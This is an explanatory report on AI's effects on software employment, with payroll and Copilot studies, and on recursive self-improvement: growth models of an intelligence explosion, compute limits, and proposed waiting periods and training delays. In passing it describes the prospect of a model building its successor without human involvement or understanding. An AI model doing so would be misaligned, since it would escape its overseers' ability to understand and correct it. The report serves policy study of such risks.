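Technology employers in the US announced 178,450 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas (Blumenfeld 2026, *Challenger Report*). That is 16% more than a year earlier and the most of any industry, while cuts across the whole economy fell by 41%. Employers blamed AI for 142,393 cuts, or 21% of the total for all industries, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese news report on Challenger's data.

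That 21% is weak evidence about what AI has done to jobs, because employers choose which reason to give. A company that tells investors it is automating sounds better run than one that admits to weak sales or over-hiring. The numbers also change far more from month to month than AI's abilities do. Employers attributed 20,992 cuts to AI in November, more than 16 times as many as in October. Challenger and the labor-data firm Lightcast say that a layoff plan must name the work that AI changes, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026).

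Many of the cuts are also still only planned. In November, Procter & Gamble announced that it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30% by 2030. Few of those workers are programmers. According to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), Challenger said that month's AI-related cuts came from consumer goods makers and insurers as well as technology companies. By October, economic conditions had overtaken AI as the reason employers gave most often for job cuts in 2026, according to The Business Times' *US firms announce fewest October job cuts in three years* (2026).

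Layoff counts can also miss most of AI's effect. A company that stops hiring graduates doesn't announce a job cut.

### Young workers in the payroll records

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used ADP's monthly payroll records, which show workers' ages, jobs and employers, to look for changes in hiring. It ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could affect, then compared employment in more and less exposed occupations for each age group. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) extended the data to June 2026. Their main sample follows the same firms from 2021 onward and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month.

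Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms grew by 6%.

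The figures for software developers alone are similar. Employment of developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% between late 2022 and 2025, while employment of older developers at the same firms grew by 6 to 12%. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) reports these figures from Stanford's AI Index.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap came from reduced hiring, with no sign of extra departures. Slower hiring can quickly reduce young workers' employment because nobody stays under 26 for long. Suppose companies employ 100 developers aged 22 to 25, and each year they hire 25 new ones at age 22 while 25 others turn 26. If they start hiring only 20 a year, the group shrinks to 80 within four years without any layoffs.

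Young workers' employment fell mainly in occupations where people mostly use Claude to do tasks for them, and held steady or grew where people mostly work alongside it. Base pay hardly differed between jobs more and less exposed to AI, but the records leave out bonuses and shares, which are a large part of some developers' income.

### Other explanations for the fall in hiring

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators and don't claim to have measured AI's effect. Several other things changed at about the same time.

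**Interest rates.** The US Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and expensive borrowing makes companies cut projects that pay off slowly. AI models could do very little in 2022, as SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, points out. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites evidence that job postings in occupations highly exposed to AI peaked in spring 2022, and that junior and senior postings then fell roughly in parallel. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) also finds that the decline began before ChatGPT's release.

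Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, reply that interest rates affect overall employment but poorly explain a fall concentrated among beginners. The jobs most sensitive to rates, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure. Adjusting for this sensitivity left the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of jobs at about 18 percentage points, and the gap kept widening after rates had peaked. They concede that their measure of sensitivity, which is based on rate changes before 2020, may not capture how the 2022 increases affected office work.

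The gap hardly changed when Brynjolfsson and colleagues removed computer occupations from the data, and then technology firms. They cite this as evidence against two other explanations for the gap. One is that technology companies hired heavily in 2020 and 2021 and then cut back. The other is a tax change that, from 2022, stopped US companies from deducting the full cost of research, including software development, in the year they paid for it.

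This is a good reply about young workers in general, but it is much less helpful for programmers. If the gap also exists among customer service staff, something other than a technology slump must be affecting them, and AI is a plausible candidate. Programmers, however, could still have been hurt by the slump and the tax change, in addition to any effect of AI.

**Remote work and hiring abroad.** Remote work might explain part of the gap, because it makes hiring abroad easier and training newcomers harder. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that can't be done from home, but most programmers can work from home. Lambert and Schindler used professional profiles and job postings and found that remote work accounted for much of the apparent effect of AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied this method as closely as they could to payroll data, AI exposure still predicted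 less hiring of young people.

Education is the hardest objection to answer. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates cuts the 18-point gap to about 9 points. The pandemic may have left recent graduates less well prepared by disrupting their education, which would have nothing to do with AI. Or AI may be replacing the kind of knowledge that degrees teach, in which case the comparison removes part of AI's effect. The payroll data can't distinguish between these explanations.

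Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was also much smaller in a national survey (2.2 points) than in the payroll records (13.2 points). But the gap was similar in both sources for professional, information and financial services (21.3 and 23.1 points), where many programmers work, so the payroll data are probably a better guide to programming than to the economy as a whole.

In *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), a summary of the update, Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they can't yet answer definitively whether AI is the cause.

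### Firms that got Copilot early

Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, come closer to isolating AI's effect on programmers. They studied 5,414 large firms that already stored their code with GitHub when it launched Copilot for companies in January 2023. Each firm had a regular contract review with GitHub on a date set before Copilot existed. Firms can buy a new tool more easily at a review, because the lawyers, security staff and buyers are already meeting. Raymond and Dillon could therefore compare firms that happened to have an early review with those still waiting for one.

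A year after the review, firms were about 19 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still waiting, and they were hiring 7.6% fewer technical staff each month. If the whole drop in hiring came from firms that adopted Copilot because of the review, those firms must have cut hiring by about a third. The same calculation on quarterly data gives a 29% cut, with an interval from a 61% fall to a 9% rise. The 7.6% drop is statistically significant, but the effect on adopting firms is very uncertain.

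Hiring of junior software engineers dropped by roughly 40% at the firms that adopted AI because of a review, while hiring of experienced engineers showed no clear change. Junior hiring didn't fall in technical jobs that involve less coding, such as cybersecurity and systems engineering. The firms also kept hiring accountants as before, so a general hiring freeze probably doesn't explain the drop. Adoption didn't shift hiring toward India, where these firms do most of their offshore engineering.

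Raymond and Dillon also estimate that the wider downturn accounts for at least half of the fall in technical hiring after 2022. Even among firms that never adopted Copilot, monthly technical hires fell from 2.7% of technical staff in January 2022 to 1.8% in December 2024.

Raymond and Dillon's results fit with Chen and Stratton's finding that engineering headcount didn't clearly change after firms adopted agents. The average firm in their study had 823 technical workers, and 7.6% less hiring meant about 16 fewer after a year, or 2%. A gap that small is easy to miss in headcount data, but it would grow if firms kept hiring less.

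The data end in June 2025, when Copilot mostly offered completion and chat. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, although a finding that Copilot reduces junior hiring does little to help Microsoft sell it. The estimates cover only firms that adopted Copilot, and the beginners those firms turned away may have found work at smaller companies.

### Entry-level programmers

Raymond and Dillon's results suggest that companies want fewer beginners, even though trials of AI tools have often found that beginners gain the most speed. This is probably because the tools also change who does which work. Senior engineers can now give AI the routine parts of a feature, which they used to give to juniors.

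The demand formula treats all programmers as one group, so it misses shifts in work from juniors to seniors. In the case with elastic demand, customers buy 40% more software and total employment rises by 12%. If juniors' share of the work falls from 30% to 20%, junior employment falls by 25% and senior employment rises by 28%. Graduates can therefore struggle to find programming jobs even while total employment grows.

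Evidence from other countries is similar, though there too it is hard to separate the effect of AI from that of the slump. The International AI Safety Report cites a UK study in which firms with high AI exposure slowed their hiring, particularly for junior positions. In South Korea, leading technology companies have stopped hiring beginners in large annual groups, and IT job postings fell by 43% between 2023 and 2024, according to *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026). Only 4.4% of the postings were for entry-level jobs.

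Companies that stop training juniors will eventually run short of experienced engineers. No single company has much reason to prevent this, because it would pay for the training and a competitor could then hire the person away.

### Whether beginners still learn

Beginners who do get hired may learn less if AI does the work they would have practiced on. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They randomly assigned 52 mostly junior developers to complete tasks with or without an AI assistant, using a Python library that was new to them. The AI group averaged 50% on a quiz afterward, compared with 67% for the others. The AI group also finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be chance.

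Developers who asked the assistant to explain concepts did better on the quiz than those who had it write the code. But the developers chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious people who would have scored well anyway.

The result agrees with the trial of students building a web game, where those with an agent understood their own code less well. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* also describes a ten-week study of 32 undergraduates in which those who relied more on AI learned less, but weaker students may have needed more help. All three studies are small and short. Nobody has followed new developers for several years, so it isn't clear whether people who learn with AI catch up later, or whether they will still need the skills they missed.

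### Senior programmers

Experienced programmers have done better so far, but Raymond and Dillon found that firms became choosier about hiring them. Three to four quarters after a review, new hires into experienced software engineering jobs had about 1.3 more years of experience and were 4.7 percentage points more likely to have a master's degree or doctorate. External hires into these jobs fell by about 13%, while internal hires held steady. A senior engineer who already knows a company's systems is therefore in a stronger position than one looking for a new employer.

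Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge that people can write down and teach, and complements knowledge that comes from practice. In their data, employment of mid-career and older workers grew faster in occupations that depend more on experience. The developer who knows that the booking site's invoices rely on the hour of departure has knowledge that comes from practice. This gives the developer only partial protection, because an agent that reads the whole project and runs the tests can discover some of it.

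The fall in junior hiring may hurt senior programmers in other ways. Raymond and Dillon note that fewer openings elsewhere could make it harder to change jobs or bargain for higher pay. Seniors also have more code to review and fewer juniors to share the work.

### What Claude users expect

In the survey that Anthropic linked to people's use of Claude, about 10% of respondents thought they were likely or very likely to lose their job within a year, which Anthropic says is slightly below the normal rate of job loss in the US. Of those, 38% gave AI as the reason, or about 4% of all respondents. But more than a third of respondents thought a junior colleague had over a 60% chance of losing their job within the year.

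The respondents are probably right that juniors are more at risk, but wrong about how. In the payroll records, young workers have been leaving their jobs less often since 2022, including in the occupations most exposed to AI. The people most affected are those who were never hired, and a survey about colleagues would miss them.

People who delegated more of their work to Claude were more optimistic about their pay, job security and chances of finding another job. Enthusiasts may both delegate more and expect more, although the result held when Anthropic compared people who had used Claude.ai for similar lengths of time. About 57% of respondents said AI had made their skills more valuable, and 68% said they learned more with it, including those who delegated heavily. The quiz results are a reason to doubt the 68% figure, since people are poor judges of what they haven't learned.

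These answers come from frequent users of one company's product, most of whom work outside software. In an earlier Anthropic survey of 81,000 users, software engineers were among those most worried about losing their jobs, according to *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (2026).

### People in other occupations who write software

Employment statistics miss some of the people who now make software. For example, a manager who builds a scheduling tool with an agent is still counted as a manager. Many of the tools these people build don't replace programmers' work, because nobody would have paid a programmer to make them. But 27% of respondents to Anthropic's survey said AI saved them money on services they would otherwise have had to buy, and for some, those services may have included freelance development.

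Even when demand is elastic, programmers' employment might barely grow if people in other occupations do enough of the new work. Suppose again that customers want 40% more software and programmers are 25% more productive. Programmers' employment should rise by 12% if they write all the software. But if people in other jobs write a tenth of the total, programmers write 26% more than before, and their employment rises by less than 1%.

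Freelancers are the most exposed to this, since small, separate jobs are the easiest for a customer to do with an agent. The early figures don't show this effect for programmers. The International AI Safety Report cites a study in which demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply after ChatGPT came out, while demand for machine learning programming rose by 24%. But at that time a customer without programming skills could get little more than a snippet of code from a chatbot, and machine learning is a specialty that benefited from the AI boom, so the study is a poor guide to what has happened since to people who build simple websites.

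## How AI-written code could speed up AI progress

AI companies use coding agents to build better models, which then power better coding agents. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. Faster coding alone probably speeds up the loop only modestly, because AI progress also depends on research ideas and on compute, the computing power used to train and run models and carry out experiments. If AI took over all the research, progress could keep accelerating, or it could speed up once and then slow down. Published estimates are consistent with either outcome, mainly because nobody has reliably measured how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of compute.

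### Ideas, code and compute

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), a paper from the research organization Forethought, traces AI progress to two sources. Companies can use more compute, by spending more or buying better chips, and they can improve AI software, which here includes a model's design, its training method and data, and the tools around it. Better software gets the same result from less compute. Forethought estimates that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months, with substantial uncertainty.

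A researcher might suspect that a model would learn more from the same text if it saw the easier passages first. After the researcher decides that the idea deserves a test, somebody writes code to sort the text by difficulty and feed it to the model in that order. The company then uses compute to train two small models, one with the new order and one without. If the new order helps, the company repeats the test on larger models before risking the change in a full training run, because an improvement can disappear as models grow.

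If a research project takes two days of thinking, three of coding and five of small test runs, an agent that writes the code in a quarter of a day cuts the project from 10 days to 7.25, as Amdahl's law predicts. The researcher can start another experiment while waiting for the first, but that experiment needs chips too. If the company's chips are already busy, faster coding mostly makes the queue for them longer.

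Code can also save compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) cites AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that found better algorithms and so cut the training time of large language models by 1%, which is like having about 1% more chips for training. Agents also save compute when they notice a failing run early, and monitoring training runs was one of the tasks that OpenAI's agents did well.

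*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists shortages that could hold the loop back: human labor, data, and compute for training, for experiments and for running the AI systems that do research. The compute shortages are connected, because a chip can't run an AI researcher and that researcher's experiment at the same time.

### When progress feeds on itself

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* adapts a standard model from growth economics to this loop. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much AI work a company gets from each chip, and let *R* be research effort. Then

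growth rate of *A* = *k* × *R*<sup>*a*</sup> × *A*<sup>−*b*</sup>

The constant *k* only sets the starting speed. The exponent *a* measures how much extra effort helps. If *a* is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If *a* is 0.5, they make progress only 41% faster, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent *b* measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If *b* is 1, the same researchers' progress slows by half each time efficiency doubles.

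When people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as companies hire. If AI did all of it on a fixed number of chips, each doubling of *A* would let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. *R* would then grow in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate would be proportional to *A*<sup>*a* − *b*</sup>. Progress would accelerate if the ratio *a*/*b*, which Epoch calls the returns to research effort, were above 1, because the extra researchers would more than make up for the greater difficulty. If the ratio were below 1, progress would slow down.

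Forethought illustrates the two outcomes with a company whose chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two months and two papers, efficiency has doubled and the chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. The workforce keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

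If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1. If the times kept shrinking at that rate, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. Real software would reach physical limits first, but it might improve enormously before then. Forethought calls this a software intelligence explosion because it happens without any new hardware.

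Progress can be very fast for a while even if the ratio is below 1. If software efficiency first doubles in one month and the ratio is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still becomes about 30 times as efficient in a little under a year. With the same first doubling and a ratio of 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

Those examples start from a doubling time of one month because Forethought expects full automation to add a huge number of researchers at once. The chips that train a leading model today could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. But the first systems able to do the whole job might need thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thinking, in which case ten million copies would do the work of a few thousand people.

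### Estimates of the ratio

Economists can estimate *a*/*b* from past human research by comparing how fast software improved with how fast the effort behind it grew. The main estimates come from Epoch, and some of the central values below are taken from Forethought's quotations of them.

| Field | Estimate of *a*/*b* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 |
| Linear programming (a method for planning problems) | 1.1 |
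| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability (a kind of logic puzzle) | 3.5 |
| Research across the whole US economy | 0.25 to 0.32 |

The chess estimate uses the best data. Developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, measure how much each update improves its play, and Epoch converted each gain into the extra computing time needed for the same effect. It measured effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. The estimated ratio is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could be slightly above 1. If *a* is 1, each doubling would take 15% longer than the one before at the chess ratio, and 18% less time at the image recognition ratio of 1.4.

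For the other software fields, Epoch had only an average rate of improvement over several years and a count of the people publishing papers, effectively one data point per field. The image recognition estimate ranges from 0.8 to 2.4, and none of the estimates is statistically distinguishable from 1. The growth model depends on how much compute it takes to run AI researchers, but the image recognition estimate measures how much compute a system needs to learn, and the reinforcement learning estimate measures how much experience it needs. A ratio of exactly 1 therefore isn't the right threshold for either field.

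Forethought concludes that AI software probably improves faster than the difficulty of improving it grows (a ratio above 1), which would make a software intelligence explosion plausible. Most of Forethought's numbers come from Epoch, which says they don't provide strong evidence for an explosion and gives its chess estimate more weight than the others. A later paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, acknowledges that it and Forethought's paper both rely heavily on Epoch's estimates, so agreement among the three isn't independent confirmation. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* finds the evidence for a ratio above 1 suggestive but highly uncertain, which it attributes to weak data and models that don't fit the problem.

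These estimates could all be too high because they credit researchers for improvements that may also have needed more compute. Hardware improved quickly in the same years, and Epoch points out that this may have let researchers try more complicated ideas.

### Adding compute to the model

To see what a shortage of compute does, make research effort depend on both labor, *L*, and compute, *C*:

*R* = [0.5 × *L*<sup>−1</sup> + 0.5 × *C*<sup>−1</sup>]<sup>−1</sup>

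With *L* and *C* both at 1, *R* is 1. Ten times the labor shrinks the first term from 0.5 to 0.05, so the sum falls to 0.55 and *R* rises to 1.82. With unlimited labor the first term disappears, but the 0.5 from compute remains, so *R* can't exceed 2. A company that added a million AI researchers but no chips could therefore at most double its research output.

In the growth model, this stops runaway progress. If *a* is 1, doubling *R* doubles the speed of progress, so software efficiency that had doubled every six months would double every three. After that, *R* cannot rise further, but improvements keep getting harder to find, so progress slows again.

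The exponent of −1 is an assumption, though, and the result turns on it. It corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the same measure that Demirer and colleagues used for how easily extra code replaces human effort. A higher elasticity means that labor can more easily stand in for compute. Keeping the equal weights and changing only the elasticity gives:

| Elasticity of substitution | Research with 10 times the labor | Research with 100 times the labor |
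|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 |

Whitfill and Wu worked out when an explosion on fixed compute is possible in each case. Above an elasticity of 1, compute isn't a bottleneck, and progress accelerates if *a*/*b* exceeds 1, as before. At exactly 1, *a*/*b* has to be higher. If compute and labor matter equally, for example, it has to exceed 2, and of the central estimates for software, only the one for logic puzzles does. Below 1, progress can keep accelerating only if improvements get easier to find as software gets better. But then human researchers would be enough to cause an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

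An elasticity below 1 still allows a large one-time jump. The ceiling of 2 comes from giving compute a weight of 0.5. With a weight of 0.1, unlimited labor would multiply research by ten, and software that had doubled every six months would double in under three weeks.

Companies also keep buying chips, so compute won't stay fixed. In the formula, ten times the compute raises the ceiling tenfold. Epoch notes that growth can accelerate under much weaker conditions when software and hardware both improve than when only software does. But chips require factories and power stations, which take longer to build than software.

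### Whether researchers can replace compute

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from what AI companies buy. Over the past decade, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, so companies should have shifted strongly toward compute if the two are good substitutes and kept about the same mix if they aren't. If researchers became 10% more expensive relative to compute, a company would use 28% more compute per researcher with an elasticity of 2.58, but only 5% more with an elasticity of 0.5.

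The data consist of 27 observations, one per company per year, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The simplest version of the analysis gave an elasticity of 2.58, high enough for an explosion.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a version that measures computing power by the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models. As those models grow, each experiment needs more computing power, so a company can have far more chips than it used to and still run only a handful. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more large experiments.

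So the same 27 observations support opposite conclusions, and neither version is reliable. Companies don't publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of the compute used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The second version is supposed to measure the effect of the number of large experiments, but this assumption makes that number the same for every company in every year. Whitfill and Wu warn that their estimate of research compute in particular could be badly wrong.

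A different weakness of the simple version is that it may overstate how well compute can substitute for researchers, because it treats the growth in AI companies' compute as a response to lower prices. The companies also bought far more compute in those years because they had found that larger models worked better and, after ChatGPT, they had paying customers. Both versions also extrapolate far beyond their data, which describe companies with hundreds or a few thousand human employees. An explosion would involve the equivalent of millions of researchers, for whom the elasticity could be quite different.

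Much of the disagreement is about whether small experiments can stand in for large ones. Forethought argues that better algorithms have historically reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so a company with fixed compute could run more and more of them. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, however, better algorithms also make the largest models more powerful, so an experiment near that scale still uses the same share of the company's chips.

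If experiments at a thousandth of full size reliably predicted full-size results, a company could run a thousand times as many. But human researchers already extrapolate from small models, and a fixed advantage would give only a one-time gain. To keep progress accelerating, AI would have to get steadily better at predicting full-size results from small experiments.

Experiments could settle some of this, as *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues. For example, an AI company could randomly assign some research teams half the usual compute and others more AI help, then compare their discoveries over several months. Purchasing records can't show these effects, because companies choose their staff and chips together.

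### Writing the code and choosing the experiment

Coding agents save researchers time but don't by themselves get more out of each chip, whereas choosing better experiments does. If one in ten of a company's experiments leads to an improvement, raising that to two in ten through better choices has the same effect as doubling the compute for experiments. This is the main way more or better thinking could replace compute, and it is the reason Whitfill and Wu give for why the two might be substitutes. Skeptics reply that someone eventually has to test an idea, which takes compute however clever the idea is.

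In the model, therefore, an AI that writes all the code but leaves people to choose the experiments increases *L* only until those people become the bottleneck.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this limit in a growth model. Better AI helps research by reducing the compute each AI researcher needs and by shrinking the share of tasks that only people can do. Research tasks depend on one another, so plentiful AI labor on most of them can't fully make up for a shortage of people on the rest. Each effect has its own elasticity in the model. If both were 1, doubling the level of technology would double the AI research a company gets from each chip and halve the human-only share, say from 20% to 10%. If that share stopped shrinking, the remaining human-only tasks would soon limit progress, even with unlimited AI labor. The model leaves out shortages of compute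 for training and experiments, so it covers only whether AI can replace human researchers.

Researchers call the skill of picking promising experiments "research taste". In Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, say that models show signs of fast improvement at this skill, though the evidence is less clear than it is for coding. Anthropic's models have become proficient at open-ended tasks from its technical staff, where a model has to come up with several approaches and choose among them. In one project on an open problem in AI safety, the models proposed and tested their own hypotheses and improved performance by 97%. Two human researchers improved it by 23% in a similar amount of time, five to seven days.

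The result is impressive, but the comparison group was only two people, and the project had a score that showed whether an idea had worked. A model can quickly test many ideas against a score. No such score exists for deciding which problem should get a year of a company's compute, and METR found models weaker at tasks of that kind, where success depends on judgment.

### Waiting before using new models

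Some proposals for slowing the loop target the step at which a new model starts helping to build the next one. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the main proposals from an essay that Anthropic's Dario Amodei published in November 2026. Amodei treats recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, models write code for filtering data, which AI companies have had them do for years. At the other, a model would build its own successor without any human involvement or understanding, which Amodei thinks may soon be possible and would be dangerous.

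To stop short of that, Amodei wants a law that makes companies wait before using a much more capable new model to improve future models. The wait would initially be perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend it substantially. Anthropic has meanwhile adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. During that time it can still use the new model for work on alignment, security and safety, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical article in the Tech Trenches newsletter.

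In the growth model, a wait makes *R* depend on an older and smaller value of *A*. When software efficiency doubles every six months, a 60-day wait leaves a company with AI researchers about 21% less productive than the newest ones would be, and a 14-day wait leaves them about 5% less productive. If efficiency doubles every month, the losses grow to 75% and 28%. A fixed wait therefore has a larger effect when the loop runs faster. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes Amodei comparing the wait to "a control rod", which keeps the reaction in a nuclear reactor under control.

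The comparison is partly right. With any fixed wait, infinitely many doublings can no longer fit into eight months, because the AI researchers at work on any given day are always at least that many days old. But progress can still accelerate, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a more detailed model that gives an idea of how much. Lifland, who works there, reports median delays to two milestones. Gould and Bostock used the group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people:

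| Milestone | Delay from a 60-to-90-day wait | Delay from a 14-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research | About 2 months | About 2 weeks |
| AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5 to 5 months | About 4 weeks |
| Superintelligence | 126 days (60-day wait) | 37 days |

The wait delays later milestones by more than its own length because it applies to every new model, and each late model delays the next. The delays are still short because research continues in the meantime with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei argued in an earlier essay that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposed waits wouldn't provide that much time.

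All these figures come from one group's model, and the uncertainty around the medians is wide. Lifland also generously assumes that the 60-to-90-day rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company that released many small improvements might never have to wait.

How well a wait works also depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute. Suppose a company has ten times its original research labor, nearly all of it AI, and the same compute as before. A wait that cuts that labor by 75% reduces research by 21% if the elasticity is 0.5, but by 63% if it is 2.58. A wait therefore has little effect if compute is already limiting the loop, and the most effect if labor can replace compute, which is when an explosion is most likely.

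Lifland would rather cap the compute that companies can use for AI research, and the model gives a reason to agree. In the model, a cap that halves both the compute for experiments and the compute that runs the AI researchers halves research, whatever the elasticity is.

### The six-week training delay

Amodei also announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, reports that the company wanted the time to improve security and alignment and wasn't reacting to a particular incident. Amodei called six weeks substantial, saying US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

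Lifland estimates that the delay will push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, and thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is much shorter than the six-week delay because Anthropic postponed one training run but didn't stop research. Its staff and agents keep finding better algorithms, and the delayed model can use whatever they find by January. In the growth model, *R* hardly falls and *A* keeps rising. Waiting before using each new model lowers *R* every time, which is why Lifland rates even the 14-day rule as more significant, provided that companies keep it up. Amodei and Lifland are also measuring different things, since a six-week delay can reduce Anthropic's sales and its lead over competitors without making much difference to when dangerous AI arrives.

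Other critics consider the measures far too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, imagines that AI needs six more generations of Claude to reach an extreme level of ability. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, and the AI Futures model's figure is less than half that. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress.

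Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. Limiting US companies' compute, or their use of AI in research, would shrink that lead but probably not eliminate it. Each step up in ability takes several times as much compute as the last, so a company that gives up a large share of its chips loses less ground than one might expect.

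Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, would slow research only if automation passed a threshold that governments had set in advance. Companies would then have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work and to spreading existing AI. Fist and colleagues aren't certain that slowing down would do more good than harm, but they argue that governments need to prepare now to have the option.

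Any such rule also has to be enforceable. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November training date, and that the company itself decides what counts as safety work during the 14-day wait. The delay appeared in Anthropic's stock-market filing in October, so the newsletter accepts that Anthropic postponed something. Amodei's proposed law would put independent evaluators inside AI companies with roughly the same access as employees. They could check which models the agents were running on, but would still have to judge whether the work was safety research or capability research.

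## Whether AI progress has sped up so far

AI progress has probably sped up at Anthropic since late 2025, perhaps to about twice its earlier pace, and AI's help with research is probably a large part of the reason. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up at the company, although its executives say AI is now driving its gains. The speed-up looks smaller across the industry than at Anthropic, and some of it began before many people used coding agents.

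### Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), released with the model in October, examines how far AI is automating the company's own research. It concludes that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", and that AI is automating some parts of the work while people remain involved. "End-to-end" refers to the whole process, from an idea to a better model, so one step could get much faster without changing this conclusion.

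*Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ*, a Russian news report, gives the figures behind these conclusions. AI writes more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, but agents handled only 11.9% of pull requests entirely on their own in September, up from 7.5% in April. If that share kept growing at the same rate, it would pass half around the end of 2027, though two data points are weak evidence of a trend. DeepMind also surveyed 12 senior managers and specialists and found that people were still essential for choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out why a training run had gone wrong. Argon solved only about half of the tasks in an internal research test.

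DeepMind tracks its models with an index built from 92 tests. The index rose by 0.091 points a month before April 2026 and by 0.118 points a month afterward, which is 30% faster. The difference wasn't statistically significant, so it could be ordinary variation in test scores. Over six months, the faster rate adds only 0.16 points more than the old rate would, which is less than two months of progress at the old rate, so a speed-up of this size is hard to detect so soon. The index is therefore consistent with either no speed-up or a 30% one.

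Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more investment and compute. In September, Logan Kilpatrick of DeepMind had described Gemini 4 as the company's largest and most ambitious pre-training run, according to the Romanian news report *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI* from Playtech.ro. Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

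### What Google's executives say

Google's executives have sounded much more confident. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said at a round table about Argon that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill" (RSI is recursive self-improvement). *Sergey Brin Sebut AI Google Memasuki Fase Perbaikan Diri* (2026), an Indonesian news report, quotes him as saying that researchers and models now work side by side on the next version. Two weeks later, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI was already helping Google train and release models faster, according to therandomarchivist's personal newsletter, *2027*.

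Mint (2026) reports that in a Financial Times interview in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who became head of Google DeepMind in August, credited self-improvement for both the faster development of models and their better performance.

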